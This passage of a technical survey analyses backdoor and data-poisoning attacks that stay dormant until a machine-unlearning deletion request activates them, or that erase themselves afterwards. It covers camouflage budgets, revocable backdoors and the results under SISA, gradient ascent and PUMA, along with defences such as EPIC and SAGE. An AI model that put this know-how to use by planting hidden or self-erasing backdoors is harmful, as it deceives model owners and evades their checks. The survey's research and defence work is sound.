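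Weights are also hard to interpret when the two quantities have different scales. In a synthetic example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the poison points were obvious outliers at $\alpha=1$ but lay among the clean data at $\alpha=0.6$, because the detectability term dominated the sum. Dividing each term by a reference value made the transition more gradual. Zhao and colleagues chose weights of 2 for activation and 0.02 for visibility in their trigger generator. The activation term is a classification loss and the visibility term is a squared pixel distance, so the hundredfold difference in weight does not make visibility a hundred times less important.

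Published attacks on unlearning use both weighted sums and hard limits. Di and colleagues fix $\varepsilon$ and the numbers of points in advance but set no explicit limit on the visible change. The attack on graph networks combines a weighted sum of two of its three goals with a hard limit on each fake account's links.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that each poison point moves the target image's score one unit towards the wrong class, each camouflage point moves it one unit back, and the label flips when the score reaches 100. The attacker wants the score to stay at or below 50 before the deletion, so that random variation in training does not flip the label early. With $p$ poison and $c$ camouflage points, and all the camouflage deleted,

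$$\text{score before}=p-c\le 50,\qquad \text{score after}=p$$

To reach a score of 150 after the deletion, the attacker needs 150 poison points and 100 camouflage points. To reach 200, they need 200 poison points and 150 camouflage points. Each extra unit of strength therefore requires two more points, one of each kind. Without the 50 extra camouflage points, the score before the deletion would be 100 and the label would flip at once.

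The two aims conflict here only because the attacker's points are limited. With unlimited points, the attacker could keep the score at zero before the deletion and make it as high as they liked afterward. With $B$ points, the highest possible score after the deletion is $(B+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is the limit on the score before the deletion. For an attacker with 250 points, lowering $\tau$ from 50 to 0 therefore reduces the highest possible final score from 150 to 125.

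A weighted sum would not find the mixture of 150 and 100. With 250 points in total and at least as much poison as camouflage, it comes to

$$\alpha p-(1-\alpha)(p-c)=(3\alpha-2)\,p+250\,(1-\alpha)$$

If $\alpha$ is above two thirds, the best choice is 250 poison points and no camouflage points, which flips the label immediately. If $\alpha$ is below two thirds, the best choice is 125 poison points and 125 camouflage points. At exactly two thirds, these two choices and all mixtures between them are equally good. Rescaling the two terms would only move this threshold. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues obtained intermediate solutions partly because they designed a curved risk function, whereas both terms in this example are linear.

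### Budgets for one target image

Based on the example, adding more poison without adding camouflage should make concealment fail. Di and colleagues varied both amounts on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and $\varepsilon=16$, with six trials per setting. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| Poison | Camouflage | Poisoning succeeded | Camouflaging succeeded, of those | Complete attack |
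|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| 1% | 1% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| 1.5% | 1% | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| 2% | none | 5 of 6 | – | – |

With camouflage fixed at 1%, raising the poison from 1% to 1.5% cut the camouflaging rate from 80% to 20%, as expected from the example. The example also implies that only the difference between the amounts of poison and camouflage affects concealment, and the two settings in which poison exceeded camouflage by half a percentage point did have similar rates, 40% and 20%.

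These are differences of two or three trials. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as four of five versus one of five about 20% of the time. But a separate experiment with five trials per setting supports the same conclusion. Doubling the poison from 1% to 2%, with camouflage still at 1%, lowered the camouflaging rate from 80% to 20% at $\varepsilon=16$ and from 75% to 40% at $\varepsilon=8$. At $\varepsilon=16$, the two experiments together give eight successes in ten with equal amounts of poison and camouflage, and two in ten with excess poison. If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, but the experiments may share some targets.

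Di and colleagues also tested how much using part of the budget for camouflage reduces poisoning success. With a budget of 2%, poisoning succeeded in 83% of trials whether the attacker used the whole budget for poison or split it evenly between poison and camouflage. The attack had apparently already reached every target it could with 1% poison, which left the other 1% available for camouflage.

The poison was tested without the camouflage present, so the rows with 1% poison also show the result of using a smaller budget of 1% entirely for poison, which succeeded in 83% of trials. Splitting that budget evenly between poison and camouflage leaves 0.5% poison, which succeeded in only 33%. Concealment therefore weakened the attack when the budget was small but had little effect when it was large.

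### Larger perturbations and data augmentation

An attacker can also strengthen the poison by changing each image more. In the support vector machine experiment, with ten trials per setting, raising $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 16 made poisoning succeed more often and camouflaging succeed less often.

With gradient matching, the larger perturbation may not have actually weakened concealment, because seven complete attacks succeeded at each perturbation size. The camouflage may have hidden the same seven targets both times and failed only on three more that the larger perturbation successfully poisoned. With flipped labels, the larger perturbation resulted in only one fewer complete attack in ten trials.

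The neural network did not show this pattern consistently. With 1% poison and 1% camouflage, raising the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 16 increased poisoning success from 80% to 100% and camouflaging success from 75% to 80%. With 2% poison, poisoning succeeded every time at both sizes, but the larger size lowered camouflaging success from 40% to 20%.

Data augmentation, in which the owner randomly alters images during training, had the opposite effect to a larger perturbation. Without augmentation, poisoning succeeded in 100% of trials and camouflaging in 20%. When the owner flipped half the images horizontally, the rates were 86% and 33%. When the owner also rotated images by up to ten degrees, poisoning fell to 60% and camouflaging rose to 100%. The complete attack therefore worked in 20% of trials without augmentation and 60% with flips and rotations. In the worked example,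 augmentation would have this effect if it weakened every point by the same proportion. The scores before and after the deletion would both fall, which can help an attack whose poison was too strong for its camouflage.

Each setting reportedly had five trials, but five trials cannot give a rate of 86%. More seriously, camouflaging succeeded in 20% of cases in the unaugmented runs but 80% in runs from the other two experiments that used the same network, perturbation limit and budgets. The random seeds, which determine the target images, differed. Changing the targets therefore affected the result as much as increasing the amount of poison by half, so the tables support the direction of the budget effect but can't establish its size.

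### When more camouflage strengthens activation

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues obtained a result that the worked example does not predict. They kept the poison at 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) and varied the amount of camouflage. Their standard deletion request on this dataset names 250 camouflage images, and the owner carries it out by gradient ascent. The table gives averages over three runs.

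| Camouflage per poison image | Camouflage images | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 35.08% | 79.64% | 93.44% | 86.23% |
| 1 | 500 | 30.77% | 83.07% | 93.16% | 84.66% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 21.84% | 85.62% | 93.28% | 83.91% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |

More camouflage hid the backdoor better before the deletion and made it stronger afterwards. The example predicts the first effect but not the second. Under exact retraining, extra camouflage should have no effect on the activated backdoor if the owner deleted all the camouflage, and should weaken it if the owner deleted only 250 images.

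The discrepancy arises partly because, in the example, deleting a point only removes that point's unit. Gradient ascent can also push the model towards the backdoor, because it reverses the camouflage gradients, which oppose the backdoor.

Control experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the rise has even less to do with camouflage. When they trained a model on the poison without camouflage and then had it forget the same number of random clean images, its ASR rose from 60.72% to 83.64%. In another control, they took the full dormant model and applied the update to the clean originals of the camouflage images. ASR rose from 12.67% to 36.78%, compared with 87.87% when the owner deleted the camouflage. About 24 of the 75 points of activation could therefore come from the disturbance that gradient ascent causes, and the other 51 depend on forgetting the camouflage.

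The ASR of 83.64% without camouflage is in the middle of the range in the ratio table, so these models seem to end up between about 80% and 88% after gradient ascent whether they started with much camouflage or none. The extra camouflage lowered the ASR by 22 points before deletion but raised it by only eight afterward. The published table doesn't include the spread across the three runs, so the eight-point rise is less certain than the 22-point fall.

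The example also assumes that each point has a fixed strength. Zhao and colleagues optimise their trigger and camouflage together, so more camouflage may let the trigger generator make a stronger trigger without exposing it early. This would explain the higher ASR after deletion if they retrained the generators for each ratio, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did.

These gains make the attack easier to detect in other ways. The number of crafted images rises from 750 to 2,000, or from 1.5% to 4% of the training set, which gives a screener more to find. Accuracy after deletion falls from 86.23% to 83.24%. At the lowest ratio, deletion lowers accuracy by 7.2 points, about as much as forgetting random clean images from a clean model (7.4 points), but at the highest ratio the drop is 10.1 points. An owner who checks accuracy after each deletion would then have more reason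 to suspect something.

This experiment therefore does not test whether stealth and strength compete for a fixed number of images. To test that, Zhao and colleagues would have to hold the total at, say, 2,000 and vary how the attacker divides them. Their table shows only that an attacker who supplies more camouflage can improve both ASRs at once under this unlearning method.

Larger camouflage sets can also reduce accuracy before the deletion. *ReVeil* uses five camouflage images per poison image. With its small patch trigger, adding camouflage barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 83.05% with poison alone to 83.04%. Its warping trigger needs crafted images to make up a share of the dataset ten times as large, and on traffic signs adding camouflage lowered accuracy from 94.36% to 91.59%.

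### Backdoors that a deletion switches off

In October 2025, Song and colleagues described a revocable backdoor, which reverses the order of events in a dormant attack. It is active as soon as training ends, and the attacker later has some of the poison deleted to remove the evidence. The attacker wants a high ASR before the deletion and a low one after it. The backdoor is never dormant, but as in a dormant attack, one set of images must serve opposite aims before and after a deletion.

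The attacker keeps all labels correct and trains a trigger generator on simulated deletions. A later attack by Zhao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, is similar, but this attack uses one loss to make the trigger work before the deletion and another to make it fail afterwards.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker poisoned 2,500 images, 5% of the training set, and later had 250 of them deleted. A short first-order update lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.36% to 25.12% and accuracy from 94.34% to 90.05%. UnrollSGD, a more thorough approximate method, lowered the ASR to 4.42% but accuracy to 82.93%. Even with fuller erasure, the attacker leaves a visible trace because accuracy falls.

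Song and colleagues report that a stronger backdoor was harder to erase. They first varied the number of poisoned images.

| Share of data poisoned | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69.73% | 5.34% |
| 1% | 71.98% | 7.62% |
| 2% | 84.38% | 12.19% |
| 3% | 89.93% | 13.00% |
| 5% | 98.36% | 25.12% |

This is partly because the attacker deleted 250 images each time, which was all of the poison at a 0.5% poisoning rate but only a tenth of it at 5%. Varying the trigger strength gives a cleaner comparison because the numbers of poisoned and deleted images stay the same. Tripling the strength from 0.04 to 0.12 raised the ASR from 71.82% to 99.91% before deletion and from 9.71% to 44.40% after it. Increasing the strength further had little effect on either rate.

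The conflict also appeared during the optimisation. At each step, the attacker computes how to change the generator to make the backdoor stronger, with gradient $g_b$, and how to change it to make the backdoor easier to erase, with gradient $g_u$. The cosine between them stayed at about −0.65, so an improvement in one aim tended to undo the other. Song and colleagues reduced the conflict by using the same poisoned and deleted images in every round, and by removing part of the opposition from the second gradient whenever the two conflicted:

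$$g_u'=g_u-0.6\,\frac{\langle g_b,g_u\rangle}{\|g_b\|^2}\,g_b$$

The reported cosine then rose to about −0.35. This is weaker evidence of reduced conflict than it looks, because the cosine may have been measured after the correction. In that case, the formula alone accounts for nearly all of the change. It shrinks the opposing component from 0.65 to 0.26 of the original gradient's length and leaves the perpendicular component at 0.76, which gives a cosine of −0.32 even if the aims conflict as much as before.

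The resulting backdoors are better evidence that the correction helped. Without the fixed images and the correction, the attack success rate was 98.57% before deletion and 68.60% after it. With them, the rate was nearly the same before deletion, at 98.36%, but more than 43 points lower afterwards, at 25.12%. Dropping the erasure loss gave 97.50% before deletion and 32.52% after it, so pursuing both aims without resolving the conflict between them left a more persistent backdoor than ignoring erasure.

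The trade-off would probably be more severe if the owner retrained. Deleting 250 images would leave 2,250 poisoned ones, or 4.5% of the original training set, and even 3% was enough for an ASR of 89.93%. The attacker would therefore have to delete far more of the poison, which would make the request more conspicuous.

### Law, budget effect or artefact

In the published evidence, a stronger activation does not always require a more visible poison. In the label-flipping construction of Di and colleagues, the attacker must add one mislabeled copy of each poison image. With two classes and a linear loss, these copies hide the poison perfectly, and deleting them releases it at full strength.

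For camouflaged attacks under exact retraining, the trade-off comes mainly from the attacker's limited budget of points. If the owner later deletes all the camouflage, it can reduce the harm only by using up points that would otherwise have been poison, or by making the attack too conspicuous to carry out. The results for one target image fit this account, but they come from five or six trials per setting.

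Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in ordinary poisoning, where making poisoned points harder to detect also makes each one less harmful, and the attacker compensates by supplying more of them. This is realistic when the training data comes from many identical sensors with the same weakness, since compromising another sensor takes little extra effort. Adding points is much harder for an attacker who has to upload thousands of photographs from one account.

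Designs without camouflage depend more on the method. Arazzi and colleagues plant a deliberately weak signal and rely on the deletion to amplify it, so their attacker cannot add camouflage to offset a stronger signal. Song and colleagues use a single generator for both stealth and activation strength. Zhao and colleagues argue that these aims interfere with each other when one generator serves both, so they use separate generators for the trigger and the camouflage. In their ablation, however, removing the activation loss made the backdoor less dormant before deletion and weaker after it, which suggests that the two aims do not always compete.

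None of these attack papers proves a bound on how much harm an attacker can achieve for a given visible change and number of points, and their experiments cannot supply one. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note, solving their bilevel problem exactly is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and gradient methods may stop at a solution that is only locally best. A measured trade-off therefore records what one attack achieved, and a better optimiser might make the attack both stealthier and more harmful.

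A general bound does follow from differential privacy, a property of some training methods which guarantees that adding or removing one point barely changes the distribution of trained models. In its strict form, removing a point can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\kappa}$, where a smaller $\kappa$ means stronger privacy. Applying this once for each of $k$ deleted points gives, for exact retraining and averages over training runs,

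$$\text{ASR after}\;\le\;e^{k\kappa}\times\text{ASR before}$$

This bound links harm to visibility, but it is too loose to matter for most of the attacks described here. It rules out a rise from 5% to 80% when the attacker deletes 500 points only if $\kappa$ is below 0.0055, and practical systems often use values of 1 or more. None of the teams discussed in this section trained their victim models with differential privacy, so the bound does not apply to their results.

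## How the unlearning method changes the result

A camouflaged attack works when the deletion really removes the camouflage, whereas an attack that deletes its own poison works because the deletion goes wrong. To separate the two effects, write $\theta_{\text{re}}$ for the model that retraining without the forget set would give, and $H$ for the harm a model does. Then

$$H(\theta_{\text{after}})=H(\theta_{\text{re}})+\big[H(\theta_{\text{after}})-H(\theta_{\text{re}})\big]$$

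The term $H(\theta_{\text{re}})$ is the harm from the remaining data, and the bracketed term is the harm from unlearning error. A method that comes closer to retraining reduces only the harm from unlearning error, so it protects an owner against injected nodes or condensed images, but not against camouflage. It may even help a camouflaged attack, because a less precise method can leave some of the camouflage's influence in the model.

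Several of the earlier comparisons fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of *UBA-Inf* was 16 to 20 points lower after approximate deletion than after retraining. Activation was also weaker under approximate deletion in the *BadFU* tests with a patch trigger and in *UBA-ORL*.

Unlearning can also be judged by how well it removes a trigger, rather than by how closely it matches retraining. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) consider an owner who has found only part of the poison in a training set. Retraining without that part fails, because the undiscovered poison teaches the new model the trigger again. They instead use the known samples to remove the trigger from the existing model, and report an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. This approach suits an owner who knows which samples are poison. In a camouflaged attack,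 however, the deletion request names images that teach the model to ignore the trigger. A method that generalised from them to similar images could remove more of that protection than the attacker asked for.

### Attacks on methods with a guarantee

Di and colleagues retrained the model from scratch in nearly all their experiments. They expect their attack to also work against any provable approximate unlearning method, because such methods are designed to produce a model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one, which misclassifies the target.

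The guarantee of certified removal makes it possible to put numbers on this. Let $p$ be the probability that the retrained model gives the target the attacker's label, and $q$ the same probability after approximate unlearning. Applying the guarantee to this outcome and to its opposite gives

$$q\;\ge\;\max\big\{\,e^{-\varepsilon}(p-\delta),\;\;1-e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)-\delta\,\big\}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, an attack that works 90% of the time under retraining must work at least about 73% of the time under the approximate method. For an attack that works 20% of the time under retraining, the guaranteed minimum is only about 7%. The guarantee that limits the damage from deleting poison therefore also preserves some of a camouflaged attack's success.

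The argument is sound, but it covers few of the cases that matter. The guarantee has to hold for the whole deletion request, and a guarantee for single deletions weakens quickly when an attacker asks to delete 300 images. Many provable methods also need a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Di and colleagues give this as one reason they could not test such methods on their networks.

### The test with amnesiac unlearning

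The researchers tested amnesiac unlearning, which carries no comparable guarantee. The model's owner subtracts the parameter changes made by every training batch that contained a deleted image, then trains briefly on the remaining data. Each CIFAR-10 experiment used about 200 gigabytes of memory.

The camouflage set was 1% of the data and the poison set was 0.5% or 1%, with five trials per setting. In each setting, poisoning succeeded in two trials and camouflaging succeeded in both of those, so the complete attack worked 40% of the time. Di and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective.

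Accuracy is the problem. The clean model was right on 91.3% of test images, but the poisoned models averaged 76.5% and 76.0%. The method itself could cause a loss of this size. If the owner used shuffled batches of 100 images, as in the other neural-network experiments, about 63% of batches would contain at least one image from a forget set of 1%:

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Subtracting all those updates would discard most of the training, and the short repair afterwards might not restore it.

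This does not explain why the camouflaged models did equally badly, with averages of 72.2% and 76.5%. The camouflaged model is the one the owner has before any deletion, so its accuracy should be near 91%. Di and colleagues give no reason for the low figures. If the figures are correct, the owner would have noticed a serious fault before the attacker requested deletion, and the poison would fail the accuracy condition for dormancy.

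The two successes are unlikely to be due to the model's poor accuracy alone. If a model with a 24% error rate spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give the target the attacker's label about 2.7% of the time, and the probability of this happening at least twice in five trials would be below 1%. Real errors cluster among similar classes, such as cats and dogs, so the true chance is higher for some targets. A control that unlearned the same number of ordinary images would have shown whether poor accuracy alone could explain the successes.

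### When unlearning leaves the influence behind

Later work casts doubt on whether practical unlearning methods imitate retraining at all. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight approximate methods the complete poison set to forget and up to a tenth of the original training computation. They tested the methods on two models, a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 data and the 355-million-parameter language model GPT-2 with film reviews. None of the methods matched retraining across the different kinds of poison. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Hidden Poison*.

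One of their tests detects leftover influence even when the model's predictions look normal. They add random noise $\xi_z$ to some training images and keep a record of it. After the unlearning, they take the gradient $g_z$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image and compute

$$I_z=\frac{\langle g_z,\;\xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon_p\,\|g_z\|}$$

where $\varepsilon_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has kept nothing of the noise, these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A positive average means that the noisy images still influence the model. Most of the methods passed a standard privacy test, which guesses from the loss whether an image was in the training data, but none of them fully removed the noise.

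How well each unlearning method worked depended on the type of poison. With 1,250 images poisoned to lower overall accuracy, further training on the remaining data raised accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. The same method usually failed against targeted poison. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poison on the image model but not on the language model. It also reduced the image model's accuracy to chance when the poison was meant to lower overall accuracy.

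Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures and checked both on linear models. Poison moves the parameters much farther than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the owner has planned. It also moves them in a direction nearly at right angles to the gradients of clean data, so training on clean data hardly moves them back.

These results do not show that camouflaged attacks would fail under the same methods. The data remaining after deletion was clean in the experiments, but after a camouflage deletion it still contains the poison set, whose gradients point towards the attacker's goal. Further training on that data would reinforce the poison without the images that used to oppose it. A method that fails to remove a poison could therefore still activate a camouflaged one, though this is an inference from how the methods work, and Pawelczyk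 and colleagues did not test it.

Gradient ascent can also remove too much. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, compared the predictions of 100 unlearned CIFAR-10 models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the model close to where it started or broke it. Some runs on ten random images came close to retraining, but an owner would have had to know the right step size and stopping point in advance. Alternating ascent with training on the remaining data worked for one forget set without breaking the model. It used about 25% as much compute as retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

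They trace the trouble to the similarity between the deleted and the remaining data. For a forget set $F$ drawn at random, they bound the gap between the retrained model's accuracy on $F$ and its accuracy on test images:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}}-\text{Acc}_F|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

A model that has properly forgotten 250 random photographs still classifies them about as accurately as other photographs. The probability that the two accuracies differ by ten percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. An owner who raises the loss on the 250 photographs until the model misclassifies them has therefore pushed its accuracy on them below that of a model retrained without them.

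### Three methods against the same attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack and competing attacks under sharded retraining (SISA), gradient ascent (which they call first-order unlearning), and PUMA, which estimates the influence of the deleted images and reweights the remaining data to compensate for their removal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 before and after the deletion.

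| Attack | SISA | PUMA | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8.91% → 89.01% | 13.74% → 86.99% | 12.67% → 87.87% |
| *UBA-Inf* | 14.69% → 89.32% | 17.36% → 84.16% | 17.36% → 54.09% |
| UNCLEAN, original | 14.28% → 83.49% | 22.84% → 47.43% | 22.84% → 41.65% |
| UNCLEAN, training records only | 15.78% → 76.73% | 21.28% → 52.29% | 21.28% → 39.45% |
| Sleeper Agent with added camouflage | 37.63% → 99.40% | 42.81% → 67.63% | 42.81% → 62.46% |

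The new attack reaches nearly the same ASR under all three unlearning methods, while the rival attacks are much weaker under gradient ascent. Part of this advantage probably comes from tailoring the attack to each method. Before deletion, the rivals' figures are identical under PUMA and gradient ascent, as they would be if the same poisoned model were used for both. The new attack's figures differ, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues trained its generators separately for each method. An attacker who did the same would have to know which method the model's owner used.

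Researchers simulated one unlearning method while crafting the images, then had the model's owner use the same method or a different one. The attack success rate after deletion was generally highest when the methods matched. With mismatched methods, the success rate before deletion stayed low and most pairs still activated the backdoor afterward, so an attacker who guesses the owner's method wrong often succeeds.

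The unlearning methods differ far more in how much they reduce ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model poisoned by the new attack lost 0.6 points under SISA, 10.1 under gradient ascent and 12.6 under PUMA. On ImageNet-10, the losses were 0.3, 6.7 and 13.5 points.

An owner might attribute such a loss to the attack, or the rise in attack success rate to a damaged model. Zhao and colleagues examined both possibilities with control deletions of equal size, all done by gradient ascent.

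| Trained on | Images forgotten | ASR | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Random clean images | 3.93% → 7.29% | 93.68% → 86.29% |
| Clean data and poison | Random clean images | 60.72% → 83.64% | 92.49% → 85.65% |
| Clean data, poison and camouflage | Clean originals of the camouflage | 12.67% → 36.78% | 93.35% → 86.84% |
| Clean data, poison and camouflage | Camouflage | 12.67% → 87.87% | 93.35% → 83.24% |

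Accuracy falls by 6.5 to 7.4 points in the controls and by 10.1 points in the attack, so most of the loss comes from gradient ascent. The clean model's attack success rate rises by only three points, so general damage does not create a backdoor, though it can strengthen an existing one. The experiments don't include a run in which the dormant model forgets random clean images, so they don't show how much an unrelated deletion request exposes the attack. They also don't include controls for PUMA, where accuracy fell the most.

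### How sharding affects the attacker

Sharding should make a camouflaged attack harder because the owner spreads the attacker's images over several networks, and each is trained only on its own part. Zhang and colleagues measured how many images their patch backdoor needed to keep roughly the same strength on CIFAR-10.

| Shards | Poison images | Camouflage images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 87.21% |
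| 3 | 700 | 300 | 83.20% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 600 | 81.29% |
| 7 | 1,200 | 700 | 79.83% |
| 9 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 78.36% |

With nine shards, the attacker needed about six times as many images as with one. On MNIST, the total rose from 200 to 1,500. Zhang and colleagues think each network needs a similar amount of poison and camouflage to learn the same behaviour, however small its shard. Sharding also lowered accuracy by nearly nine points on CIFAR-10, but by less than one on MNIST.

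Slicing the data within a shard had less effect. Increasing the number of slices from one to nine raised the number of camouflage images the patch backdoor needed by an average of 26.7%, and on three of the four datasets the backdoor needed no additional poison.

### Why a sixth of the camouflage is enough

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the backdoor became almost fully active after the owner deleted only 250 of the 1,500 camouflage images. They do not explain this in their appendix, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation of the published figures.

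Overshooting is a good explanation for the gradient ascent result. With so much camouflage left, a single retrained network should have an ASR of at most about 22%. By this estimate, at least 66 of the 75 points of activation are unlearning error, the bracketed term in the equation above. Under gradient ascent, this attack therefore depends mostly on bad unlearning, despite its camouflage, and a more exact method should weaken it.

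The analysis by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues shows how forgetting a few images can undo the work of many. Suppose that all the training points are copies of one another, that the model has a single weight $w$, and that the loss on each point is $e^{-w}$, with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ on large weights. Deleting a sixth of the copies leaves the average loss unchanged, so retraining gives the same $w$ as before. Unlearning that lowers the average loss on the retained points and raises it on the forgotten ones minimises

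$$e^{-w}-e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

which drives $w$ to zero. The owner asked to forget a sixth of the copies and erased what all of them had taught. Camouflage images are not copies, but they all teach the model to ignore the same kind of trigger. Gradient ascent on 250 of them could well weaken that rule as a whole, and without any training on the retained images, nothing holds it back.

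This explanation cannot apply to SISA, because retraining has no update that could overshoot. An uneven split between the shards would not explain much either. If all 250 deleted images had been in one shard, that shard would still hold about 500 camouflage and 250 poison images, and a single network trained at that ratio had an ASR of 21.84%. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, deleting a fifth of the camouflage and retraining raised the ASR by less than five points on each of four datasets. The *UBA-Inf* results are even harder to reconcile. In its designers' CIFAR-10 test, deleting half the camouflage added only 11 points to the ASR, whereas Zhao and colleagues, using a different trigger, report a gain of 75 points when the owner deleted far less.

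The SISA runs may have deleted all the camouflage. The settings specify 250 images, but the description of the attack's final stage gives no number, only that the attacker requests the unlearning of the camouflage samples. Full deletion would explain the high figures for *UBA-Inf* and Sleeper Agent, but not for UNCLEAN, which deletes ordinary images and still gained 61 to 69 points. UNCLEAN should also do better under approximate methods, since it relies on the update to amplify a weak signal, yet it gained only 18 to 31 points there.

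The attack success rate (ASR) rose by 60 to 81 points under SISA for all five attacks, although they differ in what they plant and what they delete. This suggests a common cause, perhaps some difference between the owner's original training and the retraining. The retrained networks lost at most 1.2 points of accuracy, so they were not simply broken. The simplest check would be to retrain the shards without deleting anything. If the ASR rose anyway, the deletion would not be the cause. Without that check, the experiments that deleted all the camouflage and retrained are much better evidence that exact unlearning activates a dormant backdoor.

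## Detecting and preventing deletion-activated poisoning

A model's owner can act against a dormant poison before training, after training, when a deletion request arrives, and after the deletion. Researchers have tested few defences on dormant poisons at any of these stages. Most of the evidence comes from studies of ordinary poisoning, and it applies better to some stages than to others.

### Cleaning the data before training

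Di and colleagues found that their poison and camouflage images had similar distributions in feature space, the network's internal representation of each image. They inferred that a filter based on features would remove neither set, which holds only if both sets also resemble clean images. Di and colleagues also concede that newer defences against gradient matching might stop their attack.

EPIC is a training-time defence against gradient matching. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that the smallest group of poison images that still made an attack succeed contained only about 8% of the poison when they trained a network from scratch. During training, the gradients of these effective images move away from those of the rest of their class and towards the target's gradient. Each follows a different path, so they become isolated from the gradients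 of clean images and from one another.

After a warm-up period, the owner picks a set $S$ of representative images from each class $V_c$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in V_c}\;\min_{j\in S}\;\big\|\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)-\nabla_\theta L_j(\theta)\big\|$$

and assigns every image in the class to the representative with the nearest gradient. A representative with no other image assigned to it is isolated, and the owner drops it. The owner repeats this every few epochs.

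The table shows results for 100 CIFAR-10 datasets with gradient-matching poison in 1% of the images. Spectral signatures and activation clustering filter out images that produce unusual activations inside the model. Differentially private training adds noise and limits the effect of each image.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% |
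| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 80.71% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC, strictest setting | 0.7% | 87.05% |

EPIC also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the Sleeper Agent backdoor from 78.54% to 11.55%, while accuracy fell by about six points.

EPIC discards a lot of clean data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on gradient-matching attacks with 500 poison images. EPIC dropped 39% to 40% of the training set but fewer than 100 of the poison images. Even so, the attacks succeeded only 5% to 10% of the time, which fits the finding that few poison images matter.

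Their own method, SAGE, needs a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. By default, this set has two clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each unverified image $i$ and each verified image $j$. With $v_j=1$ for a verified poison and $v_j=0$ for a clean image, the estimated probability of poison is

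$$\hat v_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images count. The owner removes the image if $\hat v_i\ge 0.5$. Against three kinds of targeted attack on CIFAR-10, this found at least 480 of the 500 poison images on average and removed at most 2% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. It was less effective against backdoors, where ASR fell from about 90% to between 13% and 46%.

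With networks trained from scratch, accuracy was about five points lower after SAGE than without a defence. A difference in training is a more likely cause than the removed images, because another filter in the same comparison removed only about 200 images and had almost the same accuracy as SAGE.

SAGE is hard to use against a dormant poison because the owner first has to find a poisoned image. An owner would normally start searching after the model misbehaved, but a dormant poison causes no misbehaviour. Looking through the images is also unlikely to reveal one. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poison images that had correct labels and slightly altered content.

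None of these tests included camouflage, but they are relevant to the second training run because the owner then trains on an ordinary poisoned dataset. *Hidden Poison* creates its poison with gradient matching, an attack that EPIC largely prevented. An owner who cleans the data again before every retraining therefore has a better chance of stopping the attack than one who cleaned it once and trusts the result. Approximate unlearning has no second training run, so the owner loses this opportunity.

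### When cleaning removes the camouflage

A filter might remove the camouflage but miss the poison. The owner would then train on roughly $D\cup P$, which would activate the attack without any deletion request. This risk is inferred from how camouflage works, and no published experiment has tested it.

The patch attack in *ReVeil* illustrates how filtering could activate the poison. The attacker submits 500 poison and 2,500 camouflage images, so poison makes up 17% of the triggered images. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the camouflage and 10% of the poison. It would catch 2,300 of the 3,000 malicious images, but the 450 poison and 250 camouflage images left would raise the poison's share to 64%. By the simplified calculation used earlier for competing labels, the model would then assign most triggered images to the attacker's class.

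The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose backdoor was more active from the start when they trained with less camouflage or none. They did not test a cleaning method.

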